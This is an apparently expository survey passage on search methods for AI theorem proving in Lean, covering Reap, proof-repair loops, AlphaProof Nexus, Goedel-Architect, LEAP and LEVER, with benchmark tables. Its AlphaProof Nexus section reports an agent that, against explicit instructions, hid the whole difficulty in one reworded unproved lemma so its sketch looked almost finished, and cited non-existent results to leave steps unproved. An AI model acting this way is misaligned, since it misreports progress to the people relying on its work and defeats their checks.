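Reap's developers compared three stages of training: before reinforcement learning, after four rounds, and after the fifth and last. The first five rows of the table cover the 151 problems that the model could solve at all three stages, and the others cover every tactic call on all 244:

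| | Before | After round 4 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean states in the search tree | 2,368 | 162 | 119 |
| Median states in the search tree | 901 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean tactics in a proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Proofs with a single tactic | 23% | 49% | 49% |
| Median characters per tactic in a proof | 19 | 23 | 66 |
| Tactic calls | 24.6 million | 18.0 million | 6.0 million |
| Tactics that Lean accepted | 58% | 61% | 35% |
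| Total time Lean spent on them | 699 hours | 1,067 hours | 805 hours |

Over training, the number of tactic calls fell by 76%, but the time Lean spent on them rose by 15%. The model had learned to do more with each tactic, such as splitting into cases and then calling an automatic solver on every case. Training encouraged this because Reap penalizes every tactic equally, however much it does.

The model also improved in ways that do not depend on how Reap counts. One miniF2F problem asks for a proof that the sum of the first n cubes equals the square of the sum of the first n natural numbers. After round 4, the model proved it with more than 50 tactics, many of which repeatedly rearranged the same expressions. After round 5, it needed about a dozen. The new proof used the induction hypothesis immediately, inserted the formula for the sum, and split the rest into even and odd cases. The developers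 selected this single example, but it shows that the shorter proof did not just pack longer tactics into fewer lines.

### How much the value function contributes

To test the value function, Reap's developers set its prediction to zero for every state and left everything else unchanged. The prover then solved 193 problems instead of 195. On the 193 problems that it solved both ways, the average proof grew from 16.5 to 17.4 tactics. (This average covers all successful searches, while the table above uses one proof per problem.)

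Other experiments found a larger effect. Meta replaced every prediction with 0.5, which still favors partial proofs with fewer open goals because the search multiplies the values. Sadi (2026), in *Analysis of artificial neural networks for solving reasoning tasks*, a master's thesis at Vilnius University, added a value function to InternLM2.5-StepProver. That experiment used beam search, which keeps a limited number of states at each depth and discards the rest for good:

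| Search | Test | With value function | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperTree Proof Search | Metamath test theorems | 57.4% | 52.2% |
| HyperTree Proof Search | Identities in Equations | 78.1% | 65.6% |
| Beam search (Sadi) | 1,000 theorems from Mathlib | 51.9% | 45.7% |
| Reap | miniF2F test problems | 79.9% | 79.1% |

The simplest explanation for Reap's small difference is that the median search tree has only three states, so the policy has usually found the proof before the value function can influence the search. Reap's selection formula may also contribute, since it rarely compares two tactics before a state has hundreds of visits. The policy had also trained on proofs from searches that used the value function, so removing the value function at the end does not undo its influence. A fairer test would repeat the training without the value function, or use problems that need deeper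 trees. Good value estimates matter more in beam search, which never returns to a state it has discarded.

A bad value function can be worse than none. When Meta trained one to predict 0 for every goal that the search had not solved, the prover's result in Equations fell to 63.1%, below the 65.6% it reached without a value function. Many of those goals were provable, but the search had not yet found their proofs.

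Longer searches helped Reap only a little. With 512 simulations per search it solved 188 problems (77.0%), and with 16 times as many it solved seven more. Running more, shorter searches may work slightly better for the same total number of simulations, since 32 searches of 2,048 simulations solved 194 problems, while 8 searches of 8,192 solved 191.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search Applications to Neural Theorem Proving* (LaBelle, 2024), an MIT master's thesis, shows a similar limit for an older model. LaBelle kept ReProver's language model and varied only the search, trying versions of best-first search, random walks and MCTS. Across all the trials, these searches together proved about 55.0% of the test theorems, less than four percentage points more than the 51.2% that ReProver's own best-first search had proved in a single attempt. For most of the remaining theorems, the model probably did not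 propose the necessary tactics often enough for any search order to find a proof.

Reap's results depended much more on which premises the model received than on the value function. Before each request, a separate network with 8 billion parameters, several times the size of the prover, selects eight theorems from the library for the model to read. Reap's developers replaced this network with Lean's versions of two classical filters, SInE and MePo, without retraining the prover. It solved 185 problems (75.8%) with SInE and 165 (67.6%) with MePo, which is 10 and 30 fewer than with the network. Removing the value function lowered the total by two. Part of the loss with the classical filters may come from a mismatch with training, in which the model had seen only the network's selections. Even so, the prover kept most of its performance with a filter that uses only symbols.

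## Writing and repairing whole proofs

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 wrote whole proofs but stored their working parts in a search tree. Many later provers drop the tree and instead generate a complete proof with a language model, check it in Lean, and try again if Lean rejects it. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving Hinges on Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, consider this simpler than tree search because the model and the proof assistant exchange less information. But the model does not receive the proof states between its tactics, which makes long proofs difficult. Lai and colleagues also argue that tree search can work with a weaker model.

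### Sampling complete proofs

These provers do much of their exploring in the text that the model writes before the proof. The model can try an idea there, drop it and turn to another, but no program stores or checks the alternatives. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares a prover's results with and without this reasoning. On miniF2F, the larger version, with 671 billion parameters, writes about 6,750 tokens per attempt when it reasons first and about 760 when it writes only the proof. With reasoning, it solves 82.4% of the test problems using 32 attempts, or about 216,000 tokens, per problem. Without reasoning, it solves 78.3% using 8,192 attempts, or about 6.2 million tokens, per problem. Some of this difference comes from training, because only the reasoning mode went through a final stage of reinforcement learning.

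The table shows how the miniF2F scores of several provers grow with the number of attempts:

| Prover | 1 attempt | 32 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-Preview (72 billion parameters) | 52.9% | 68.9% | 77.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7 billion) | 58.6% | 75.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671 billion) | 61.9% | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% |
| The same, without written reasoning | 59.5% | 73.8% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
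| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32 billion) | – | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% |

If a prover has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the pass@k formula. When p is small, the prover needs about 0.7/p attempts for a 50% chance of success and about 3/p for a 95% chance. With p = 1%, these are 69 and 299 attempts.

Real scores grow much more slowly than this formula predicts when p is set to the average success rate. The larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solves 61.9% of the problems with one attempt. If p were 61.9% for every problem, five attempts would solve 99% of them, but even 8,192 solve only 88.9%. The attempts are independent, but p varies between problems. It is close to one for the easy problems, so more attempts at those add almost nothing, and it is close to zero for the hardest. Going from 1,024 to 8,192 attempts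 solved only about six more of the 244 problems.

A very small p often means that the model keeps writing versions of the same wrong idea, and training can make this worse. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Goedel-Prover-V2* that late in training their model solved more problems with one attempt but fewer with 32, because its proofs had become less varied. They therefore averaged the trained model's weights with those of the starting model. A larger share of the starting model raised the score for 32 attempts, up to a point, but lowered the score for one.

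Using a second model can also add variety. On PutnamBench, the small DeepSeek-Prover-V2 without written reasoning solved 13 problems that the large one had missed, which raised the total from 49 to 62. The small model often used two library functions for the sizes of finite sets, and the large model never used either function in its proofs.

### Repairing a proof from its error messages

Independent sampling throws away a rejected proof even if only one line is wrong. A repair loop gives the model its failed proof with Lean's error messages and asks for a corrected version. Goedel-Prover-V2 combines the two by sampling many proofs independently and then repairing each failed one up to two times.

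With 32 attempts per problem, repair raised the larger model's miniF2F score from 88.1% to 90.4%. However, an attempt with two repairs can contain three proofs, so the model could write up to 96 proofs per problem. Without repair, 128 proofs per problem gave about the same score, 90.5%. Repair looks better when the budget is measured in tokens. Lin and colleagues allowed 40,000 tokens for an attempt with repairs and 30,000 for a single proof, so the 128 separate proofs had three times the token budget of the 32 attempts with repair.

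A longer loop, with up to five repairs and a limit of 128,000 tokens, raised the score to 92.7% with 32 attempts, slightly more than 8,192 separate proofs achieved. When Lin and colleagues kept the repair rounds but removed the error messages, the score fell considerably, so the gain came from Lean's feedback and not just from extra tries. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from its prompt lowered the score slightly. Repair also helped more on harder problems. On PutnamBench, the model solved 43 problems without repair and 57 with up to two repairs, with 32 attempts in both cases.

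Lin and colleagues also tried repairing only the faulty part of a proof. Their program extracts the goal that the proof failed to close, runs the prover on it separately, and inserts the new proof into the original. On miniF2F, this added one to two percentage points at the same budget.

A repair loop can also work on proofs in ordinary language, with a second model as the checker. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents Rethlas, in which one agent writes a proof and another looks for gaps and sends it back for revision. The checker can be wrong, so a separate system called Archon translates the accepted proof into Lean. Together, Rethlas and Archon solved a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 2014. Archon had to fill nontrivial gaps in the written proof and in the papers it cited, which suggests that the checking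 agent alone was not strict enough.

### Choosing which failed proof to repair

Correcting one error can introduce another, so a repair may make a proof worse. The result also depends on which wrong proof the repair starts from. In *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, Liu, Yu and He (2026) took ten wrong proofs of the same theorem and ran a repair loop five times from each, with up to 32 rounds per run. Some of the wrong proofs usually led to a correct one within a few rounds, and others almost never did. They repeated this for nine theorems. On average, the number of rounds varied more between starting proofs (a standard deviation of 3.4) than between runs from the same proof (2.4), although the reverse was true for two theorems.

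Their search therefore tries to start from a good proof and to avoid replacing it with a worse one:

1. Lean's automatic tactics try to prove the theorem without a language model.
2. If they fail, GPT-5-mini, a general model, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained for Lean, each write a proof.
3. If Lean rejects both, GPT-5-mini compares the two proofs and their errors, and picks the one that looks easier to complete.
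4. GPT-5-mini repairs this proof. If Lean rejects the new version too, GPT-5-mini compares it with the old one and keeps the better of the two.
5. After several rejected repairs in a row, usually a quarter of the maximum number of rounds, both models write new proofs and the search continues from the better one.

Liu and colleagues tested this on seven Lean projects whose proofs depend on the projects' own definitions and lemmas. The search solved 12.8 percentage points more theorems than the average for the two models with 32 independent attempts each, and it used 21.9% fewer model calls. This comparison favored the search because only the search used Lean's automatic tactics. Without them, it still solved 60.7% of the theorems, compared with 49.8% for GPT-5-mini and 51.7% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

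The pairwise comparison is the most distinctive part of the design, but its measured benefit is small. The search solved 59.3% of the theorems with the comparison and 57.2% with a random choice instead, a difference of about seven theorems at nearly the same cost. About 40% of the successes came from the two models' first proofs, 30% from repair and 28% from the automatic tactics. Only 1.5% came directly from new proofs written after a series of rejections, though some of those proofs gave later repairs a better starting point.

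Liu and colleagues also gave a language model the same tools and let it decide when to write a new proof and which old one to repair. The model did worse than the fixed procedure on every project.

### Adding a tree to an agent

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calls tools such as a library search, and keeps the whole conversation in its prompt. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested agents on 423 Lean tasks, each requiring a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. An agent using GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the tasks with 10 model calls per task and 95.0% with 50.

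Of the 62 hardest tasks, which concern arithmetic with very large numbers, the agent solved 20 within the first 20 calls and another 22 within the next ten. Yao suspected that it had stuck to its first idea and made progress only after abandoning it. A tree search might prevent this by keeping several approaches open.

In Yao's tree searches, a parent agent chooses the direction and sends out subagents with different advice. One design branches on partial proofs. The parent can adopt a subagent's unfinished proof as the new starting point, or go back to an earlier one. The other design branches on conversations, so that the parent can continue an earlier subagent's work with everything it has found. Calls by the parent and all subagents count toward the same budget. These are the results with GPT-5.4:

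| Method | All tasks, 10 calls | All tasks, 30 calls | All tasks, 50 calls | Hardest 62 tasks, 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.3% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 87.1% |
| Tree of partial proofs | 43.7% | 58.9% | 67.8% | 32.3% |
| The same, but the parent can resume old subagents | 44.9% | 58.6% | 66.4% | 24.2% |
| Tree of conversations | 55.8% | 76.1% | 81.8% | 45.2% |
| The same, but new subagents inherit an earlier conversation | 56.5% | 83.2% | 88.2% | 72.6% |

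The tree of partial proofs did badly because each new subagent started without what earlier ones had learned. In the first round, the subagents made about 11.5 library searches for every proof they submitted, while the single agent made 5.3 in its first ten calls. In a tactic search, the proof state usually contains everything needed to choose the next step. For these agents, the useful state also includes the lemmas they have looked up and the attempts Lean has rejected, which a partial proof does not record.

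Even the best tree solved fewer tasks than the single agent, and it used slightly more tokens. On the hardest tasks, the tree led early. After 20 calls it had solved 35.5% of them, compared with 32.3% for the single agent, and had used about a quarter fewer tokens. Yao concludes that changing direction helps when a task needs a different strategy, but interrupts the long stretches of work that other tasks need. With the weaker GPT-5.4-mini, the best tree solved 54.8% of all tasks and the single agent 57.0%. Fixation may be a real problem, but the tree usually performed worse than the single agent in these experiments.

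### AlphaProof Nexus

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus allows a similar comparison on open research problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes four agents built with it. Each edits a proof sketch, a Lean file that compiles but may leave steps open with "sorry".

**Agent A** consists of several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro that work independently. Each copy works in episodes. During an episode it edits its sketch, and Lean returns any errors after each edit. If the sketch still contains "sorry" at the end, the copy adds a comment on what it has learned, and its next episode starts from that file. All copies stop as soon as one has a complete proof.

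**Agent B** can also send open steps to AlphaProof, whose tree search the last section described. AlphaProof may prove the step, disprove it, or do neither. It runs here with a small budget, typically 400 simulations per goal, and without test-time training.

**Agent C** replaces the separate lines of work with a shared population of sketches. Since Lean can only report whether a sketch compiles and which steps are open, another model has to judge which unfinished sketches are promising. Gemini 3.0 Flash ranks seven sketches at a time by the plausibility, clarity and novelty of their strategies. The program turns these rankings into Elo ratings, the kind of score that chess players have. It then considers the 64 sketches with the highest ratings and continues with the one that has the highest value of

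score = q + 0.2 · √V / (v + 1)

Here q is the sketch's rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, v is the number of times the search has chosen the sketch, and V is the total for all 64. The formula resembles PUCT but has no policy probability. After 100 choices, a sketch never chosen gets a bonus of 2.0, while one chosen nine times gets 0.2. At that stage, the search picks any sketch among the 64 that it has never chosen before one it has chosen several times, whatever their ratings. The ratings therefore matter mainly for deciding which sketches get into the top 64.

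**Agent D** combines the population with AlphaProof. In each episode, the model starts from one sketch and is also given two others, sometimes with an instruction, such as to combine their ideas. A shared cache stores every subgoal that AlphaProof has proved or disproved, so the result can be reused if the same subgoal appears in another sketch.

Erdős problem 125 shows how Gemini and AlphaProof work together. It concerns all sums of two whole numbers, the first written with only 0s and 1s in base 3 and the second with only 0s and 1s in base 4. The question is whether these sums have positive lower density, which roughly means that they never become a vanishing share of the whole numbers. The answer is no. In one run, AlphaProof proved three of the four lemmas that Gemini had written but failed on the one that contained most of the difficulty. Gemini split that lemma into smaller steps, and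 AlphaProof then proved everything remaining in less than three minutes.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran D on all 353 Erdős problems that had a Lean statement in a public collection, with up to 3,000 episodes per problem. It solved nine for a few hundred dollars each, excluding the cost of the 344 failures, which must have been most of the total. D also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences.

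### Comparing the four agents

Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran all four agents on the nine problems that D had solved. They ran C and D ten times per problem, with ten subagents in each run. For A and B, they made 100 single-agent runs and put them into groups of ten. The table shows how many of the ten runs or groups found a proof:

| Erdős problem | A: separate agents | B: with AlphaProof | C: with a population | D: with both |
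|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 138 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 152 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 12(i) | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Each of the other five | 10 | 10 | 9 or 10 | 9 or 10 |

A, which has neither AlphaProof nor a population, solved all nine problems. D was two to five times cheaper than A and B on problems 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient on the others. The costs for B and D exclude AlphaProof, which adds about $60 per problem, but including it would not change this pattern. C did no better than A on any problem, so the population seems to have helped only when combined with AlphaProof, and mostly on one problem.

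The choice of problems makes the comparison hard to interpret. The researchers chose all nine because D had solved them, and they did not run A on the other 344. A might have solved some that D missed, or it might have failed on many that D would solve in a second run. Much also depended on chance, since D solved Problem 152 in the original search but in only one of the ten later runs. If D had a similar 10% chance of solving other problems, it missed most of them.

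The language model made a larger difference than the search design. A solved none of the nine when either of two smaller Gemini models replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. AlphaProof's tree search alone also solved none, with more than twice the computing time it had when used as a tool. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose D for the large run because, when they planned it, simple agents had done poorly on competition problems. They attribute A's later success to better language models and Lean's feedback, and expect D's remaining advantage to shrink.

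They also looked at the highest-rated sketches from a sample of problems that D had failed to solve. D had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that was only a slight rewording of the theorem. Such a sketch compiles and has only one open step, so it can look almost finished even though D has made no real progress. D did this despite an explicit instruction not to. The ratings did not filter these sketches out either, even though the rating model's instructions called it unacceptable to leave the central idea unproved. In other sketches, D had left lemmas unproved, claiming that they were known results, but these results did not exist. Neither mistake can lead to a false proof, but both waste episodes and can fill the population with dead ends.

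### The search behind the Navier–Stokes proof

Much less is public about the search that produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Live Science (2026) reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work by a single agent.

We cannot tell from these numbers how the agents searched. They could have worked separately like A, shared a population like D, or divided the proof into lemmas. OpenAI does not seem to have published how the agents chose what to pursue, which failed attempts they shared, or what the run cost. It is also unclear whether the agents wrote Lean code during the search or translated a finished argument afterwards.

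There is also a dispute over how much of the method the agents had to find. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents started from a known method, the 88 hours cover a much smaller search than if they found it themselves.

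## Searching over lemmas in AND/OR graphs

A tactic search builds a proof one step at a time, while the systems in the last section write or repair a whole proof at once. A search over lemmas falls between the two, with each move decomposing a goal. A language model writes a proof sketch that derives the goal from a few new lemmas, Lean checks the derivation, and each lemma becomes a new goal.

One sketch of a proof that n(n+1)(n+2) is always divisible by 6 uses two lemmas, that the product is divisible by 2 and that it is divisible by 3. Lean can check that the theorem follows from these lemmas before either is proved. Another sketch uses induction on n and needs only the lemma that (n+1)(n+2) is even. As in a tactic search, the theorem is an OR node and each sketch is an AND node, but a single sketch can cover pages of mathematics.

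Proving lemmas separately helps because a mistake in one doesn't force the model to redo the others. Suppose a proof has four difficult parts and a model independently gets each right 30% of the time. It will write the whole proof correctly in 0.8% of attempts, so it needs about 123 attempts on average. Trying each part separately takes about 13 attempts in total, and each is shorter.

The hard part is then finding the right lemmas. Lean's check shows that they imply the theorem, but not that they are true or easier to prove than the theorem.

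### From one layer of lemmas to several

*Draft, Sketch and Prove*, which Albert Jiang, Sean Welleck and colleagues published in 2022, established this pattern for Isabelle. A language model drafts an informal proof and turns it into a formal sketch with gaps, and classical provers try to fill them. The method breaks a proof down only once, so it cannot split a gap further if the provers fail.

Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, made the decomposition recursive. Their system for Lean combines a general language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the best version, with a smaller model trained to write Lean proofs:

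1. The small model makes four attempts to prove the theorem.
2. If they fail, Gemini looks up library theorems, writes an informal proof, and turns it into a Lean sketch.
3. Gemini restates each gap as a separate lemma, and Lean checks that the theorem follows from these lemmas.
4. The small model makes four attempts at each lemma. If they fail, Gemini judges whether the lemma is true and well stated. If it isn't, Hilbert returns to step 2 with this feedback.
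5. If the lemma seems correct, Gemini tries to write a short proof. Hilbert treats a failed proof of more than 30 lines as a sign that the lemma needs splitting.
6. Hilbert decomposes the remaining lemmas in the same way, up to five levels deep.

On miniF2F, the small model alone solved about 75% of the test problems in four attempts. Hilbert solved 98.4% with two levels of decomposition and 99.2% with five. These results do not isolate the effect of decomposition, because deeper searches also use far more computing time. On problems that needed decomposition, Hilbert called Gemini 548 times on average.

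Hilbert solved 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 88 with the open model gpt-oss-120b. Without Hilbert, gpt-oss-120b had solved 86 of 644 by repairing its own proofs. Recursive decomposition therefore added almost nothing when this weaker model wrote the sketches.

### Keeping lemmas from different attempts

If Hilbert cannot prove one lemma of a sketch, it starts again with a new sketch, even if it has proved all the others. ByteDance's Seed-Prover (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) keeps proved lemmas in a pool for each problem. Its model writes lemmas before the main theorem, so Lean can check each one separately and later attempts can reuse those that pass.

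For the hardest problems, Seed-Prover first generates about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, such as that an unknown function is injective or periodic, and tries to prove or disprove each. It adds the ones it proves to the lemma pool and uses them to generate more conjectures. After several days, the pool contains thousands of facts. Seed-Prover then ranks them and gives the model a few hundred for its attempts at the theorem.

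This is a forward search, like saturation, except that a language model selects which consequences to look for. Saturation provers usually rank short clauses highest, while Seed-Prover favors lemmas that it rarely managed to prove, because these often turned out to be crucial. It drops lemmas that have short proofs or that a language model rates as irrelevant.

Seed-Prover needed this method for three of the problems it solved from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A setting that uses less compute, and gives extra attempts only to lemmas that the main proof needs, raised its PutnamBench score from 201 to 331 of 657 problems. Chen and colleagues do not compare the conjecture pool with another use of the same days of computing, so the pool's contribution is hard to judge.

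### Rewriting the whole plan

A pool keeps lemmas but does not say how they fit together. Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Architect*, store the whole plan as a graph called a blueprint, in which each lemma lists the definitions and other lemmas that its proof may use. Their system works in rounds:

1. A language model writes the blueprint as a Lean file. A program checks that it has no cycles and that every lemma contributes to the theorem.
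2. Provers work on all open lemmas in parallel. Each prover receives only its own lemma and the definitions and lemmas listed for it.
3. A prover that fails returns either a formal disproof of the lemma or a written diagnosis, often with suggestions for smaller lemmas.
4. A model uses these reports to rewrite the graph. It keeps the lemmas that already have proofs, and the next round begins.

In one problem, the blueprint included the lemma that every non-decreasing function f from the natural numbers to the integers that satisfies f(ab) = f(a)f(b) for all a and b has the form f(n) = n^k. The prover disproved this with the function that is always 0. The next blueprint added the condition f(1) = 1, which excludes that function. Across PutnamBench, the provers disproved at least one lemma in 292 of the 672 problems (43%).

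Goedel-Architect solved 200 of these problems with the first blueprint and a total of 508 after 16 rounds of rewriting, at an average cost of 44 cents per problem. On a random sample of 200 problems, it solved 76.0% after eight rounds, while a single agent with the same language model and tools solved 54.5% in 32 attempts and generally needed more tokens.

Chung and colleagues also ran Hilbert's method with their model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in both roles. Hilbert solved 83.6% of the miniF2F problems, compared with 99.2% for Goedel-Architect. This comparison controls for the model, but it may be unfair to Hilbert because its limits and prompts were designed for other models.

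Finding the plan seems to have been the main obstacle for nine problems. Goedel-Architect failed on each of them in 4 to 12 runs. When it started from an informal proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro, it solved all nine in a similar number of runs. But Gemini is a stronger model, so it may have supplied the central idea as well as the structure.

### LEAP's shared graph

A blueprint holds one plan at a time. LEAP, the system that Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, developed at Google and UCLA, keeps alternative plans in one AND/OR graph. It uses only a general language model, normally Gemini 3.1 Pro. To work on an open goal, it takes these steps:

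1. It looks up the goal's dependencies and related lemmas in the graph.
2. Gemini writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean, and revises it in response to Lean's errors.
3. If this direct attempt fails, Gemini writes an informal plan with new lemmas and turns it into a Lean sketch. Only the new lemmas may contain "sorry".
4. LEAP adds the sketch to the graph if it passes three checks. Lean must accept it, the graph must stay free of cycles, and an LLM reviewer must judge that the lemmas are relevant, easier than the goal, and likely to lead to a proof.
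5. LEAP continues with the new lemmas in the same way. If a sketch leads nowhere, it backtracks and tries another.

Lean checks one sketch at a time, so it cannot detect cycles itself. It would accept both a sketch that derives lemma A from lemma B and another that derives B from A.

Different sketches can share a lemma, which LEAP then has to prove only once. In the divisibility-by-6 example, the fact that one of two consecutive numbers is even would help with both sketches. Gemini may also add lemmas that the current sketch does not need but a later one might.

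LEAP searches depth-first. The graph saves repeated work, but LEAP doesn't use it to compare plans and choose the most promising.

Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on Lean-IMO-Bench, their collection of 60 olympiad-style problems, half in a Basic set and half in an Advanced set. To measure the effect of the shared graph, they also ran a version that stores a plain tree and does not share lemmas between branches:

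| Method, all with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| 128 separate proofs | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| One proof with up to 20 revisions | 36.6% | – |
| LEAP with a plain tree | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| LEAP with a shared graph | 83.3% | 56.7% |

The largest gain on the Basic set comes with decomposition, although LEAP also has a larger budget than the methods in the first two rows. Sharing lemmas then adds three solved problems on the Basic set and five on the Advanced set.

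These numbers are small, but the results by subject make them more convincing. In every subject except advanced combinatorics, either the graph version solved all the problems or the tree version solved none, so the graph version solved every problem the tree version did, plus eight more. In advanced combinatorics, each version solved two of eight problems, though not necessarily the same two. If the versions were equally good, a result at least this one-sided would occur at most 4% of the time.

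The experiment does not show why sharing helps, because the graph version has two advantages over the tree version. It can reuse finished proofs, and its model also receives lemmas from other branches when it plans.

LEAP also solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition and all nine Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved. In a larger project, it wrote more than 5,000 lines of Lean to prove part of a result about Hamiltonian cycles whose informal argument takes about 20 pages.

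### Does the reviewer help?

The evidence for the reviewer comes from a single problem, Putnam 2025 A5. LEAP needed two runs to solve the problem with the reviewer and failed in all eight runs without it. This suggests the reviewer helps, but chance could also explain the difference. If LEAP had a 20% chance of success per run without the reviewer, it would fail all eight runs 17% of the time.

One of the runs without the reviewer shows what can go wrong. The goal was to prove that two sets of permutations, PermsA and PermsB, have the same number of elements. LEAP decomposed it as follows:

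- **Goal:** PermsA and PermsB have the same number of elements.
- **First lemma:** the same statement, but with the definitions of the two numbers written out.
- **Second lemma, from which the first follows:** PermsA and PermsB have the same number of elements.

Each derivation is valid, but the second lemma is the original goal under a new name. LEAP treated it as a new goal and repeated the same decomposition until its budget ran out. Its cycle check did not prevent this, presumably because it did not treat the two statements as the same node.

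The two statements are identical, so a program could have detected the repetition by comparing them. That would have been simpler than using an LLM reviewer, which Kung and colleagues use this example to support. A reviewer is more useful when a lemma slightly rewords the goal. Even then it may fail, since the model that rated sketches for AlphaProof Nexus did not filter out such lemmas.

### LEVER's search for the cheapest plan

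Depth-first search can spend a long time on a poor sketch before it tries a better one. LEVER, by Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LEVER*, estimates how much money each plan would still cost and works on the cheapest. It combines the estimates with two rules:

- The cost of a sketch is the **sum** of the costs of its lemmas, since it needs them all.
- The cost of a goal is the **minimum** over its alternatives, since it needs only one.

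A proved goal has no remaining cost, and a false goal has infinite cost. These costs exclude money already spent, because no later choice can recover it.

Every unproved goal also has one imaginary alternative, a sketch that the model has not yet written. The estimated cost of this sketch is called the goal's prior. A language model sets the prior by reading the goal and picking one of seven price ranges, from under 1.6 cents to over 51 cents. In a test on 64 goals, it picked the right range 34% of the time and came within one range 75% of the time.

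LEVER starts at the theorem, follows the lowest-cost alternative at each goal, and follows all the lemmas of each sketch it reaches. When that alternative is the prior, it asks the model for a new sketch or a direct proof. If the goal already has a sketch, LEVER asks for another only when the best existing one would cost more than 1.85 times the prior. Repeated attempts at the same goal typically vary by this factor, so a smaller difference may be noise.

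The priors improve as LEVER learns what attempts really cost. If V₀ is the original estimate for a goal and v₁ to v_k are the costs of k attempts, the new estimate is

(V₀ⁿ · v₁ · v₂ · … · v_k)^(1/(n+k))

where n is the number of attempts that the original estimate is worth. With n = 1, an estimate of $0.20 and one attempt that cost $0.80 give a new estimate of $0.40. A failed attempt has no final cost, so LEVER multiplies the estimate by 1.85 instead.

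### A small graph by hand

Suppose theorem T has a prior of $0.40, and the model's first sketch needs lemmas A and B, with priors of $0.10 and $0.50. The sketch would cost $0.60. This is more than T's prior but less than 1.85 × $0.40 = $0.74, so LEVER keeps the sketch and starts work on both lemmas.

It proves A directly. For B, the model writes a sketch with two further lemmas, priced at $0.40 and $0.80. Their sum of $1.20 exceeds 1.85 × $0.50 = $0.93, so LEVER asks for another sketch of B before it works on either lemma. The new sketch needs only lemma C, at $0.30:

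| Node | Calculation | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| First sketch of B | $0.40 + $0.80 | $1.20 |
| Second sketch of B | C | $0.30 |
| B | the cheaper of the two | $0.30 |
| Sketch of T | A (proved) + B | $0 + $0.30 = $0.30 |

LEVER now works on C. If C turns out to be false, the second sketch of B gets an infinite cost, but the first sketch is still in the graph, so LEVER can return to it or request a third.

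When several sketches share a lemma, counting it once for each use overestimates the effort a plan needs, but counting it only once makes finding the plan that needs the least effort NP-hard. As a compromise, LEVER counts each shared lemma toward one goal, normally the one whose sketch introduced it, and leaves it out of the totals for other goals' sketches.

### The link to AO*

The sums and minimums come from AO*, a search method from the 1970s for finding the lowest-cost solution in an AND/OR graph. AO* also expands the plan with the lowest estimated cost and passes new costs back up the graph. It is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost solution if its estimates never exceed the true costs.

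LEVER cannot offer this guarantee because its estimates may be too high or too low. AO* also assumes that expanding a node always gives the same result, so it never needs to expand a node twice. A language model may write a better sketch on its second attempt, which is why LEVER needs priors for goals that already have sketches. Jain and colleagues proved in Lean that if the priors are exact, the value at the root is the lowest cost of any solution in the graph built so far. Their proof counts shared lemmas once per use and does not cover the noisy estimates LEVER uses in practice.

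### LEVER against a single conversation

Jain and colleagues compared LEVER with an open-source agent from the company NearAI, which keeps the whole proof attempt in one conversation. NearAI's agent had already solved all 672 PutnamBench problems and led the benchmark's ranking. Both systems used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with a budget of $3 for each of 80 problems:

| | NearAI's agent | LEVER |
|---|---|---|
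| Problems solved | 80.0% | 96.3% |
| Average cost per problem | $1.44 | $0.95 |
| Input tokens per problem | 42.0 million | 17.9 million |
| Output tokens per problem | 0.36 million | 0.62 million |

LEVER's average cost is 34% lower than that of NearAI's agent. Nearly all of the difference comes from counting the full $3 for each unsolved problem. Each system spent about $67 on the problems it solved, but LEVER solved 77 and NearAI's agent solved 64.

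Jain and colleagues credit the savings to smaller contexts. A single conversation grows with every attempt, and the model rereads it at each turn. LEVER starts a separate conversation for each lemma, containing the overall plan and the parent's conversation, compressed if it is long. This may also explain why LEVER did better than a single agent while the trees in Yao's thesis did worse, since new subagents in those trees often lacked earlier findings.

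Part of the 34% depends on how the researchers priced repeated text. Providers charge much less for input they have recently processed and cached. Jain and colleagues assumed that this applied to 90% of the input for both systems, but NearAI's long conversation benefited more from the cache. At the prices actually charged, LEVER cost 16% less than NearAI's agent and solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 86.3%.

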